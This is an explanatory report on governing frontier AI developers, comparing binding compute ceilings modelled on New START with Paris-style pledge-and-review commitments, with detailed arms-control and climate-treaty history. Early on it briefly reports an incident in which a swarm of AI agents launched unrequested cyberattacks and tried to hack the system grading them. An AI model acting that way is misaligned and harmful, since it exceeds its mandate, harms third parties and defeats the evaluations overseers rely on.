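# Binding numerical ceilings and pledge-and-review commitments for frontier AI developers

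## What a fixed ceiling and a reviewed pledge are

A binding numerical ceiling is a legal obligation not to exceed a stated quantity, which may be the same for every party or different for each. The New START treaty, for example, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Under pledge and review, each party writes its own commitment, and the parties report on their commitments and review them at intervals. The Paris Agreement on climate change uses this structure. Every five years, each country submits a target of its own choosing, called its nationally determined contribution. Writers on AI policy now recommend both structures for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

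### What there is to limit

Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. The usual measure of a training run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations, called FLOPs. Larger runs tend to produce more capable models, so the total is a rough sign of a model's abilities.

The worry is about those abilities and how quickly each generation of models follows the last. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, one of the leading developers, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI systems do a growing part of the work of building their successors, and he dates a drastic acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system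 grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei thinks that within six to twelve months a swarm with the same faults and more skill could take over the entire internet.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) grants that it was reasonable to be suspicious of warnings from leading AI companies, but finds their concern much harder to dismiss since a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned with a warning about self-improving AI. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on "pacing" the frontier. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean moderating when AIs above a given capability level appear in a jurisdiction.

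Developers have already made written commitments to restrain themselves. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies agreed to set thresholds of intolerable risk and to stop development if a model breached them, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, lists frameworks that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had published by February 2025. These commitments are pledges because each company sets its own thresholds and can change them.

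### Four questions

| | Binding numerical ceiling | Pledge and review |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the number? | The parties together, by negotiation | Each party, for itself |
| Is the number legally binding? | Yes | No, though the duty to submit one may be |
| How do others check compliance? | They measure the quantity and compare it with the limit | They read each party's reports and review progress |
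| How does the number change? | By formal amendment, or through a clause that allows adjustment | Each party replaces its pledge at the next round |

In practice, the answers are less closely linked than the table suggests, and people most often confuse them when discussing legal force. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* classes the Paris Agreement as legally binding, but Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former president of the American Society of International Law, wrote in Project Syndicate in December 2015 that "It is not law." They disagree mostly about definitions. Slaughter requires fixed rules that courts can enforce and that carry sanctions. The Review requires only that a treaty oblige its parties to do something, and Paris obliges them to submit targets. Under either definition, a country does not break the law by missing its target.

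A treaty can bind states to a procedure while leaving every number voluntary. It can also be binding without setting any numerical limits, like the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights and democracy. A call for a "binding AI agreement" therefore leaves open whether any numerical limits would be binding, which is the most important question for a comparison with START.

Before parties can check whether anyone is above a ceiling, they need a counting rule, an agreed convention for what counts against the limit and for how much. They also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the talks in early 1963 on a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban depended on inspections of suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three inspections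 a year, and Washington wanted seven. Both figures were political judgments about how much uncertainty to tolerate, not results derived from seismology. The treaty that the two governments signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

Governments have since become much less willing to accept intrusive checking. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) lists Russia's war in Ukraine and American unease about China's nuclear build-up as obstacles to an extension. An inspected ceiling for AI would revive a practice that its main users have let lapse.

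The Paris Agreement avoids the difficulty by not issuing verdicts on compliance. Countries report, experts assess the reports, and the compliance procedure is designed to be "non-adversarial, and non-punitive". Slaughter describes this as transparency in place of compliance.

Her strongest point, on the last row of the table, is that permanence gives a treaty authority, but by the time governments have negotiated permanent numbers for a fast-moving problem, both the problem and the available technology will have changed. Under Paris, the parties return with new pledges every five years, and each pledge is expected to be stronger than the last, which is known as the ratchet. Her objection is strong against a treaty that only a formal amendment can alter, but weaker against one with an adjustment clause, which lets the parties change the numbers without a new ratification.

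### Ceilings and triggers

The best-known FLOP figures in AI law are triggers, meaning that a developer who exceeds one takes on duties but is not forbidden to go further. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists the main examples. The EU's AI Act puts a general-purpose model in its "systemic risk" class if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, imposed reporting duties above 10²⁶ FLOP. The paper describes such thresholds as an "initial filter" for finding the models that deserve a closer look.

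A training-compute ceiling prohibits training runs above a set amount of compute. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would ban development above an agreed figure, which Scholefield and colleagues give as 10²¹ FLOP, ten thousand times below the EU's trigger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), combines a ceiling with a lower threshold for oversight. States led by the US and China would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and those below 10²² would be unrestricted. Several models already exceeded the proposed ceiling when the draft appeared, including DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP according to the draft.

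A ceiling also differs from a ban, at least in principle. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) distinguishes arms limitation treaties such as New START, which let states own a weapon but limit how many, from prohibitions like the one on anti-personnel land mines. Scher and colleagues deliberately combine the two by proposing a ceiling on FLOP that is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

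A trigger can act like a ceiling when it requires developers to stop. Wagman wants Washington and Beijing to agree on early warning signs, such as rapid growth in the share of AI research done by AI alone, and to slow or pause specified work when the signs appear. Until then, everyone could go as fast as they like. Scholefield and colleagues would allow AI safety institutes to halt a project above their threshold if audits found the risk unacceptable. Daley proposes a trigger with no duty to stop, under which the two governments would declare runs above a set size, accept monitoring and carry on. Daley says this is a weaker agreement than a cap, but it remains plausible between rivals who both mean to continue.

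### Defection

A party can fail an agreement in four ways, and three of them may be perfectly lawful.

Arms-control negotiators worry most about hidden breaches, in which a party exceeds the limit and conceals it. For AI, this could mean operating a secret cluster of chips or splitting a run into pieces that each stay below the threshold. A good counting rule has to anticipate such splitting. Preventing hidden breaches depends on incentives as well as detection. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma* states that companies should gain more from following the rules than from secretly breaking them. Wagman applies the same test to states and concedes that perfect verification is impossible.

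A party can openly weaken its own commitment by rewriting it to demand less. Under pledge and review this harms only the party's reputation, while under a ceiling it would need the other parties' consent. A pledge that is weak from the start has much the same effect. The Harvard International Review essay notes that governments may hesitate to punish a neighbour's missed target for fear of drawing attention to their own.

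A party formally exits an agreement by announcing its withdrawal and waiting out any notice period, after which its obligation ends. Legal form gives little protection against this. Donald Trump has taken the United States out of the Paris Agreement twice. The INF Treaty, a verified ban on a whole class of American and Soviet land-based missiles, collapsed in 2019.

An agreement is weaker when some parties never join, because those outside add to the danger themselves and give members a reason to leave. The United States did not ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty with binding targets, partly because China had signed without having to cut its emissions. Perlo (2025) argues in *After Paris* that the American refusal essentially scuttled the protocol's carbon caps.

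### Drift and substitution

Technology can make a limit ineffective even when every party obeys it, because negotiators usually limit a measurable proxy for the danger instead of the danger itself. Examples include missile launchers as a proxy for destructive power and FLOP as a proxy for what a model can do.

Proxy drift is the weakening of the link between the quantity a ceiling limits and the danger it is meant to limit. If each launcher comes to carry ten warheads instead of one, a cap on launchers still holds but protects much less. In AI the drift is fast. Scher and colleagues expect models at their 10²⁴ ceiling to be more capable, potentially much more, by the time any agreement took effect, because algorithms and training data keep improving. Proposals therefore include regular revision. Miotti and Wasil would have governments review their cap at least once a year, and Scholefield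 and colleagues cite other researchers who think reviews may be needed every couple of months.

In substitution, the proxy stays accurate, but a party obtains the dangerous result through an activity that nobody has limited. Daley's example is inference-time scaling, which gives a finished model more computation while it works on an answer. This can add capabilities without a new training run, so a limit on training would not cover it. Lowering the FLOP ceiling corrects for drift but does not prevent substitution.

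A ceiling can instead apply directly to dangerous capabilities, as company safety frameworks do when they list forbidden ones. This avoids using FLOP as a proxy, which is only loosely tied to danger. But capabilities are much harder to measure than FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues report that changing the wording of a test prompt can significantly alter a model's score, and that the UK's AI safety institute does not think evaluations can certify a system as safe.

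### Paris, arms control, or both

Published support for a Paris-type agreement on AI comes with reservations. Stilinovic, Bailo and Hutchinson, in Route Fifty's *AI is moving fast. Climate policy provides valuable lessons* (2025), recommend the climate framework because it evolved to manage risks that nobody can forecast precisely, but they admit that it has not yet been shown to reduce emissions meaningfully. The Harvard International Review essay praises the framework's breadth, since freedom to choose targets probably helped bring in more than 190 parties, but concedes that most experts who compare AI and climate would prefer a scientific monitoring body to a treaty.

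Advocates of arms-control limits assume that rival states will not trust each other. Scher, in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, models US-Chinese rules on START because each side could verify them without taking the other's word. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) prefers the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties, which combine legal obligations with inspections. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, want arms control early because AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can write rules. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second, so Washington should be ready to threaten throttling and to give it up in exchange for a mutual deal on pacing. Perlo warns that 21 years of climate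 conferences produced an agreement whose central cuts are voluntary, and wants serious talks on enforceable AI agreements now.

Climate policy also has a fixed ceiling in the EU's emissions trading system, where covered emissions have fallen by roughly 47 per cent. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) takes that system as its model and proposes a total cap on compute for high-stakes training runs. Developers could trade permits, which would cost more for those with weaker safeguards.

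Others want to combine the two. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (Pearls and Irritations), Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, argues for commitments that evolve as they do under the Paris Agreement. She also wants the testing, limits and verification used in nuclear control, because she thinks flexibility is not enough where political trust is weak. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites both nuclear inspections and the Paris Agreement as models.

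Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject arms control for AI altogether. They argue that "count-and-cap" logic suits weapons but not AI, because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with no change that an inspector could see. They also expect China to cheat while American courts hold American firms to the rules. Their first argument is strong against limits on how people use a model but weaker against limits on training, which needs large sites with many chips and a lot of power. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and finds that many of their uses of it remain valid despite such differences, including learning that a particular nuclear policy would fail for AI.

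The objection that there is too little time is harder to answer. In a passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic accepts the INF Treaty as a precedent for verification, but says that such regimes took decades to build and that there will not be that much time for AI.

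## START and New START: warhead limits from 1991 to 2026

Several proposals for a hard limit on AI borrow from the treaties that capped American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, the long-range weapons each country can use to strike the other's homeland. Land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched missiles, and heavy bombers carry these weapons. From 1994 until February 2026, at least one such treaty was always in force.

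The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I on 31 July 1991. It allowed each side 6,000 accountable warheads on no more than 1,600 delivery vehicles (missiles and bombers). The Soviet Union broke up before the treaty took effect, leaving strategic weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. All four countries and the United States carried out the treaty and reached the agreed levels.

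The short Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) of 2002 lowered the limit to 2,200 warheads but had no counting rules or inspections of its own. New START replaced it on 5 February 2011 and gave the United States and Russia seven years to come down to three limits: 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. Each government could choose its own mix within those limits. The limit of 800 was meant to stop either side from keeping a large reserve of empty launchers and filling them quickly, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains.

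| | START I | SORT | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1994–2009 | 2003–2011 | 2011–2026 |
| Warhead limit | 6,000 accountable | 2,200 | 1,550 deployed |
| Limit on missiles and bombers | 1,600 | None | 700 deployed; 800 launchers and bombers in total |
| How a missile counts | A fixed number of warheads for each type | No agreed rule | The warheads actually mounted on it |
| How a bomber counts | One warhead, or eight to ten if it carries long-range cruise missiles | No agreed rule | One warhead |

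### What the numbers counted

New START's warhead limit was 74 per cent lower than START I's, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The two treaties counted warheads differently, so that percentage does not measure how many warheads were removed from missiles.

New START counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, however many weapons were available for it. On 1 March 2014 the United States had 89 deployed heavy bombers, 11 B-2s and 78 B-52s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, so the whole force used up 89 of the permitted 1,550 warheads. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that up to 800 nuclear weapons are now available for American bombers, though that estimate is a dozen years later than the bomber count. The rule can also overcount. The United States took its bombers off alert in 1992 and put their weapons in storage, so on an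 ordinary day the 89 bombers would have carried no nuclear weapons. The rule is a convention that anyone who can count aircraft can apply.

Other rules fixed when a missile or launcher began to count. An ICBM counted from the day it first left the factory, a silo from the day its door was first installed and closed, and a submarine's launchers from the day the submarine was launched. Without these rules, the two sides could have argued over whether each unfinished silo counted.

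Much of each arsenal lay outside the limits. New START's warhead limit, for example, applied only to deployed strategic warheads. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia has about 4,400 warheads available for use, of which about 1,796 are deployed strategic warheads, 810 are strategic warheads in storage, and 1,794 are for shorter-range weapons.

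### How a breach would come to light

Each government declared the number, type and location of its weapons in a shared database and notified the other of changes. Inspectors visited missile, submarine and air bases, where they could compare the number of warheads on a missile with the declared number. Each side also monitored the other with satellites and other intelligence systems, which the treaty calls "national technical means", and promised not to interfere with the other's systems or hide weapons from them. To cheat on a large scale, a government would have had to file false declarations, get them past inspectors and hide the evidence from satellites.

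New START had no judge and no penalties. A party with a complaint could take it to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a standing body of the two governments. If talks failed, the complaining party could accept the breach, respond in kind, or withdraw. Withdrawal required three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that had put the party's supreme interests at risk.

Confirming a treaty violation can be slow even when the accusation is specific. The Obama administration accused Russia in 2014 of developing and testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty. The Kremlin denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Images of debris confirmed only in early 2026 that Russia had fired the missile in Ukraine.

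### What the declarations show

In March 2014 the United States declared 778 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,585 warheads, both above the limits that would take effect four years later. Russia declared 498 and 1,512, both below the limits. Russia's warhead count then exceeded the 1,550 limit for several years, which the treaty allowed before the deadline, and later fell. Both countries were within the limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018.

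Between 2011 and its last declaration, the United States cut its counted warheads by 381 and its deployed missiles and bombers by 220. Russia last declared its forces for 1 September 2022, when it had 1,549 warheads and 540 deployed missiles and bombers. The warhead limit of 1,550 therefore constrained Russia, while the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers mostly constrained the United States.

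It is harder to say how much of this the treaty caused. The Federation of American Scientists credits both the treaty's limits and the two countries' modernisation plans, and each country would have retired some old missiles anyway. The treaty does seem to have had some effect, because both governments designed their new forces on the assumption that neither would exceed the limits.

### Missile defence, new weapons and China

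The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 also set a numerical ceiling. From 1974 it limited each side to one site with no more than 100 interceptor missiles. It was meant to make limits on offensive weapons acceptable, because a country that fears its missiles will be shot down wants more of them.

President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in December 2001, and the treaty ended six months later. The withdrawal was lawful because the treaty let a party leave if it disclosed the extraordinary events behind its decision (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Bush cited the danger of missile attack by terrorists and hostile smaller states.

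Russia responded to the U.S. withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by declaring, the day after it took effect, that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that had never entered into force. START II would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could now place roughly 400 additional warheads on such missiles.

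By the time New START was signed, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had made warhead ceilings easier to accept, was no longer in force. The two governments acknowledged in New START's preamble that offensive and defensive weapons were connected, but they set no limit on missile defences. The only related rule barred them from putting interceptors in launchers for offensive missiles, or offensive missiles in interceptor launchers. Kristensen and colleagues think Russia's nuclear modernisation is partly a response to its leaders' belief that American missile defence will one day threaten their ability to retaliate.

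New START allowed modernisation, and a replacement missile counted like the old one. Russia's Sarmat, a heavy ICBM meant to succeed a Soviet design, would have counted from the day it left the factory. New kinds of strategic weapon were harder to fit into the treaty's categories. A party that saw one emerging could raise the matter in the commission, but the other side did not have to stop work on the weapon or count it.

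Two Russian systems exposed this gap. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that Russia tested the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, in October 2025 and claimed it flew 14,000 kilometres. It can cross continents, but no limit covered it because it is neither a ballistic missile nor a bomber. Specialists disagree about how to classify the Oreshnik, a ballistic missile that can carry several warheads. Kristensen and Korda class it as an intermediate-range missile, which would place it outside New START. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) consider it a strategic weapon and its deployment in Belarus a violation, since the treaty forbade basing strategic weapons abroad. Lewis complains that Putin treats the Oreshnik as an ICBM when that suits him and as a shorter-range missile when it does not.

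The Burevestnik and the Sarmat had little effect on the nuclear balance by 2026. The Burevestnik is probably several years from service, and the Sarmat is more than eight years late. New START's weapon categories, written in 2010, were becoming outdated, but slowly, because missiles take decades to build and replace.

China, which has never accepted a limit on its nuclear forces, was the larger gap. Kristensen and Korda estimate that its arsenal grew from about 600 warheads to 620 during 2025. China already has more ICBM launchers than either Russia or the United States, though its stock of warheads will remain much smaller than theirs. American officials increasingly argued that limits on two countries made little sense while a third was building up. Beijing has replied that its arsenal is too small to belong in the same negotiation. Moscow wants Britain and France included if China is.

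Britain sets its own warhead ceiling. In 2021, without needing anyone else's consent, it raised the ceiling from 225 to 260 and announced that it would stop publishing the size of its stockpile.

### Suspension and expiry

In 2022 Russia refused to admit American inspectors under New START, as Schneider (2026) recounts in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, which argues against keeping the limits. In February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty. He made its return conditional on an end to American support for Ukraine and said that future talks must involve France and Britain.

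The treaty provided for withdrawal but not for suspension. Schneider calls Russia's suspension illegal, and the US government found Russia in breach of its obligations. The following month a senior Russian diplomat said that Russia had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests (Isachenkov 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). The United States withheld its own data in return. By June it was offering talks without preconditions on what should follow the treaty (Madhani 2023, *White House wants to engage Russia on nuclear arms control post-treaty*). Neither government withdrew from the treaty.

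The suspension did not produce a visible build-up, but it made the central limit impossible to check precisely. The State Department said with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, but it could not certify compliance. It said Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of that year and may have exceeded it by a small number. Russia's last declared figure was 1,549 against a limit of 1,550, so two more warheads would have been a violation, and intelligence gathered from a distance could not reliably detect so few. It could still have detected several hundred, the kind of breach that would have mattered militarily.

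New START ran for ten years and allowed a single extension of up to five. In late 2020 the first Trump administration proposed a shorter extension, on condition that Russia accept new verification measures and a freeze on warheads. Russia refused. Two weeks after Joe Biden took office, the two countries extended the treaty for the full five years. To keep limits in force after that, they would have had to ratify an amendment or a new treaty, and they negotiated neither. New START expired on 5 February 2026, with its limit of 1,550 deployed warheads unchanged since 2010.

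The Federation of American Scientists says New START's expiry left strategic weapons without a treaty-bound cap for the first time since 1972. Lewis is more cautious about that claim. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, has pointed out to him that the earlier SALT I agreement also expired and that its successor, SALT II, was never ratified.

### Since February 2026

In September 2025, Putin offered to have Russia observe the central limits for a year after New START expired and then consider whether to continue. The offer did not include inspections or data exchanges. Trump told a reporter that it "sounds like a good idea to me", but he apparently sent no reply before the treaty lapsed.

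On the day New START expired, Axios reported that American and Russian negotiators had talked overnight about continuing to observe its limits, though neither president had approved anything. Two days later, Lewis and Stein discussed a handshake deal, reportedly reached on the sidelines of meetings in Abu Dhabi, to stay within the limits for six months while talks began. Lewis thought such a deal would mean little because, without agreed definitions, each side could decide for itself what counted as a deployed weapon, and without verification, the other could not object.

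American officials have since denied that any informal agreement exists, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, rejected Putin's offer and called New START a "bad deal". Moscow says it never received an answer. Russia has nevertheless said it will keep to the central limits as long as the United States does too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*.

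Talks on a replacement have not started. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that includes China. In August, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that Washington had rejected the existing limits because it wanted a better agreement, and that there was no dialogue. In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" because they would take so long. Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026) reported that Russia's military allies formally expressed regret in November that the status quo had not been kept.

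Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the declaration gave no timetable and did not mention a treaty to reduce arsenals. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

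The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) sharply criticized the result, noting that the same three countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. It calls for all five to freeze the size of their forces while Washington and Moscow negotiate.

In his statement before the meeting, Xi omitted Beijing's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China probably still holds that position, since Trump said that morning that when China is asked to stop building weapons, it asks whether the United States would give up 2,000 of its own.

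### Do both sides still keep to 1,550?

Supporters of the limits can point to the lack of a build-up. By late September, DeCamp had found no sign that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers, and Kristensen and colleagues judged in the spring that Russia appeared to remain below the limits.

The force estimates agree with this only loosely. Under New START's counting rules, the United States appears to be within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it has about 1,770 deployed warheads, but only about 1,370 of those are strategic warheads on missiles. Each bomber counts as one warhead, so that leaves room for about 180 bombers, roughly twice as many as the country had deployed in 2014.

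Russia's compliance is less certain, because the best public estimate cannot show that it is within the limit. Its estimated 1,796 deployed warheads comprise 892 on land-based missiles, 704 on submarines and about 200 at bomber bases. Kristensen and colleagues attribute the gap between their figures and the treaty's to different ways of counting bombers. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the missile warheads alone total 1,596, which is 46 over the limit. The most likely reason is an error in the estimate, since outsiders do not know how many warheads each Russian missile carries, and an error of 3 per cent would be enough to explain the excess.

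Warhead numbers may also have stayed steady because adding warheads takes time, not only because of restraint. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the United States could realistically put 400 to 500 more on its submarines, but only over many months as each boat returned to port. Doubling the 400 warheads on its ICBMs would probably take several years. The new American ICBM, the Sentinel, is at least four years late, which leaves little spare capacity for extra work. Russia could raise its deployed total by up to 60 per cent, but changing the warheads on its ICBMs could also take years. Ten months is too short for most of this work, with or without a political decision to hold back.

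Bombers are the exception, since either side could load them within days or weeks. No report suggests that either has. This is modest evidence of real restraint, although both sides also have a reason unrelated to the treaty to hold back, because loading bombers would expose live weapons to accidents and theft.

A gradual increase in warheads would be hard to detect. Lewis expects that American submarines may go to sea with more warheads and that the Russians will not know. Congress has already set aside $62 million to reopen the missile tubes, four on each submarine, that the navy closed to comply with New START. Kristensen and colleagues expect their estimates to become less reliable each year without the treaty's data.

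SALT II is the closest precedent for observing the limits of a treaty that is not in force. The US Senate never ratified it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but both governments said they would respect its limits anyway. They did so until late 1986, when the Reagan administration deliberately exceeded them. Limits in an unratified treaty can therefore last for years, but only while both leaders want to keep them.

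Russia's commitment to 1,550 warheads has become a pledge. Moscow set the number and the condition itself, and Putin will consider in 2027 whether to renew the pledge. Unlike countries under the Paris Agreement, Russia does not have to report its progress, and nobody else has a right to review it.

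## Kyoto and Paris: binding targets replaced by national pledges

Russia's warhead limit became a pledge because a treaty expired, but governments chose to make the same change in climate policy. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced them with targets that countries set for themselves.

### Kyoto's binding targets

The Kyoto Protocol gave each industrialised country a limit on its greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012, as a percentage of its emissions in 1990. Together the limits amounted to a cut of about 5 per cent. The European Union accepted a cut of 8 per cent, the United States 7 per cent, and Japan and Canada 6 per cent. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and Australia could emit 8 per cent more than in 1990. China, India and other developing countries had no limits.

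The counting rule covered six gases and converted them into tonnes of carbon dioxide according to how much each one warms the planet. It added up emissions over all five years, so one cold winter would not decide the result. A country on course to exceed its limit could buy unused allowances from another country or pay for cuts in a developing one. It broke the protocol only if it was still over its limit after that.

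For every tonne a country emitted above its allowance, it would lose 1.3 tonnes from its allowance in the next period. A country that had an allowance of 100 million tonnes and emitted 110 million would begin the next period 13 million tonnes down. The extra 30 per cent worked like interest, so that a country could not postpone its cuts without penalty. But the deduction could affect only a country that had agreed to a target for the next period. Each country would negotiate its own target, and could hold out for a looser one to offset the deduction. The protocol also required an amendment before any penalty could be legally binding, and the parties never adopted one.

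The United States, then the largest emitter, stayed out. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without setting commitments for developing ones. Bill Clinton's administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The protocol could take effect only once countries that had produced 55 per cent of the industrialised world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. Without the United States, reaching that threshold required Russia's ratification, and the protocol did not enter into force until 2005.

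Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002 and then did little to comply. By 2009 its emissions were about 17 per cent above the 1990 level, against a target of 6 per cent below. Peter Kent, the environment minister, put the cost of buying enough credits at about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The protocol allowed countries to withdraw on one year's notice, which Canada gave in December 2011. Its withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the five-year commitment period ended and long before the accounts were settled, so no penalty ever applied.

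The countries that remained bound by their targets all met them, although nine did so only by buying credits. The collapse of industrial output in Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours after 1990 also helped, because it left those countries far below their limits with allowances to sell, and the 2008 financial crisis reduced emissions elsewhere. Global emissions still grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

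Japan and Russia refused targets for Kyoto's second period, 2013 to 2020, which covered only about 15 per cent of the world's emissions. The amendment that created it entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended. Kyoto's most durable product is probably the EU's emissions trading system, which opened in 2005 to help the EU meet its Kyoto target.

At a conference in Copenhagen in 2009, governments tried and failed to agree on binding targets for the years after 2012. They settled for a list in which each country stated what it intended to do. The Paris Agreement made such pledges part of a treaty and set a schedule for updating them.

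### How the Paris cycle works

1. Every five years each party "shall" file a new nationally determined contribution (NDC) with the UN. There is no minimum target, but a party must take domestic measures aimed at the one it chooses.
2. The ratchet rests on a sentence that each new NDC "will represent a progression" beyond the last one. In treaty language "will" is weaker than the "shall" that obliges parties to file. A party may also revise its NDC between rounds to make it more ambitious. Lawyers disagreed in 2017 about whether it could use that clause to make the target weaker.
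3. Every two years each party reports its emissions and its progress. After the expert review, other governments can question the party about its report.
4. Every five years the parties carry out a global stocktake, which compares all the pledges together with the shared goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. It does not grade individual countries. The first ended in Dubai in 2023 with a call to move away from fossil fuels, and the second is due in 2028.
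5. A compliance committee of twelve experts can open a case when a party fails to file an NDC or a required report. It cannot rule on whether a target is good enough or whether the party met it, and it cannot punish anyone.
6. After three years as a member, a party can leave on a year's notice without giving a reason.

The drafters chose some of these verbs with the US Senate in mind. On the last day of the Paris conference, the American delegation insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in a sentence about rich countries' targets, because a binding target would have needed the Senate's consent.

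Anne-Marie Slaughter, writing in Project Syndicate just after the conference, expected competition to substitute for enforcement. Governments would try to outdo one another, and journalists, scientists and activists would use the published reports to publicise successes and failures. Her argument depends on governments filing on time, filing stronger targets than before, and caring about the comparison, all of which the latest round of pledges tested.

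### The 2025 round of pledges

The deadline for new NDCs, with targets for 2035, was 10 February 2025, and about a dozen countries met it. The *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) from the UN climate secretariat, the UNFCCC, counted pledges from 64 parties, about a third of the total, by 30 September. In November alone, the month of that year's climate conference, 53 parties filed, according to the UN Development Programme (UNDP), which counted 128 by the end of the year. More than 50 governments that had planned to announce pledges at the conference postponed them until 2026, and India and Argentina were the only G20 members that had still not filed.

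By 18 November 2026 the count had reached 167, or about 86 per cent of the parties, according to the UNFCCC's draft *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). Most governments eventually file, but up to 21 months late. They seem to respond more to the annual conference, where ministers face each other and the press, than to the official deadline. First progress reports were due at the end of 2024, but the same draft lists only 140, so more than 50 parties still had not submitted one.

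A lower emissions target for 2035 than for 2030 does not necessarily mean a stronger pledge, because countries have five more years to reach it. The International Energy Agency compared the yearly pace of cuts in *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026) and reached the conclusion in its title. Countries can formally satisfy the ratchet by continuing to cut emissions at the same pace.

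They can also satisfy it with targets that require nothing new. Many countries are not on course to meet their pledges. Those that are have typically set targets much weaker than what their emissions trends would deliver anyway, according to the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj's summary of the UN's findings (Rogelj, 2026). A government that knows its emissions will fall by 20 per cent can promise a 10 per cent cut and report success. Outsiders can see this because the reports are public, but the treaty gives them no way to object.

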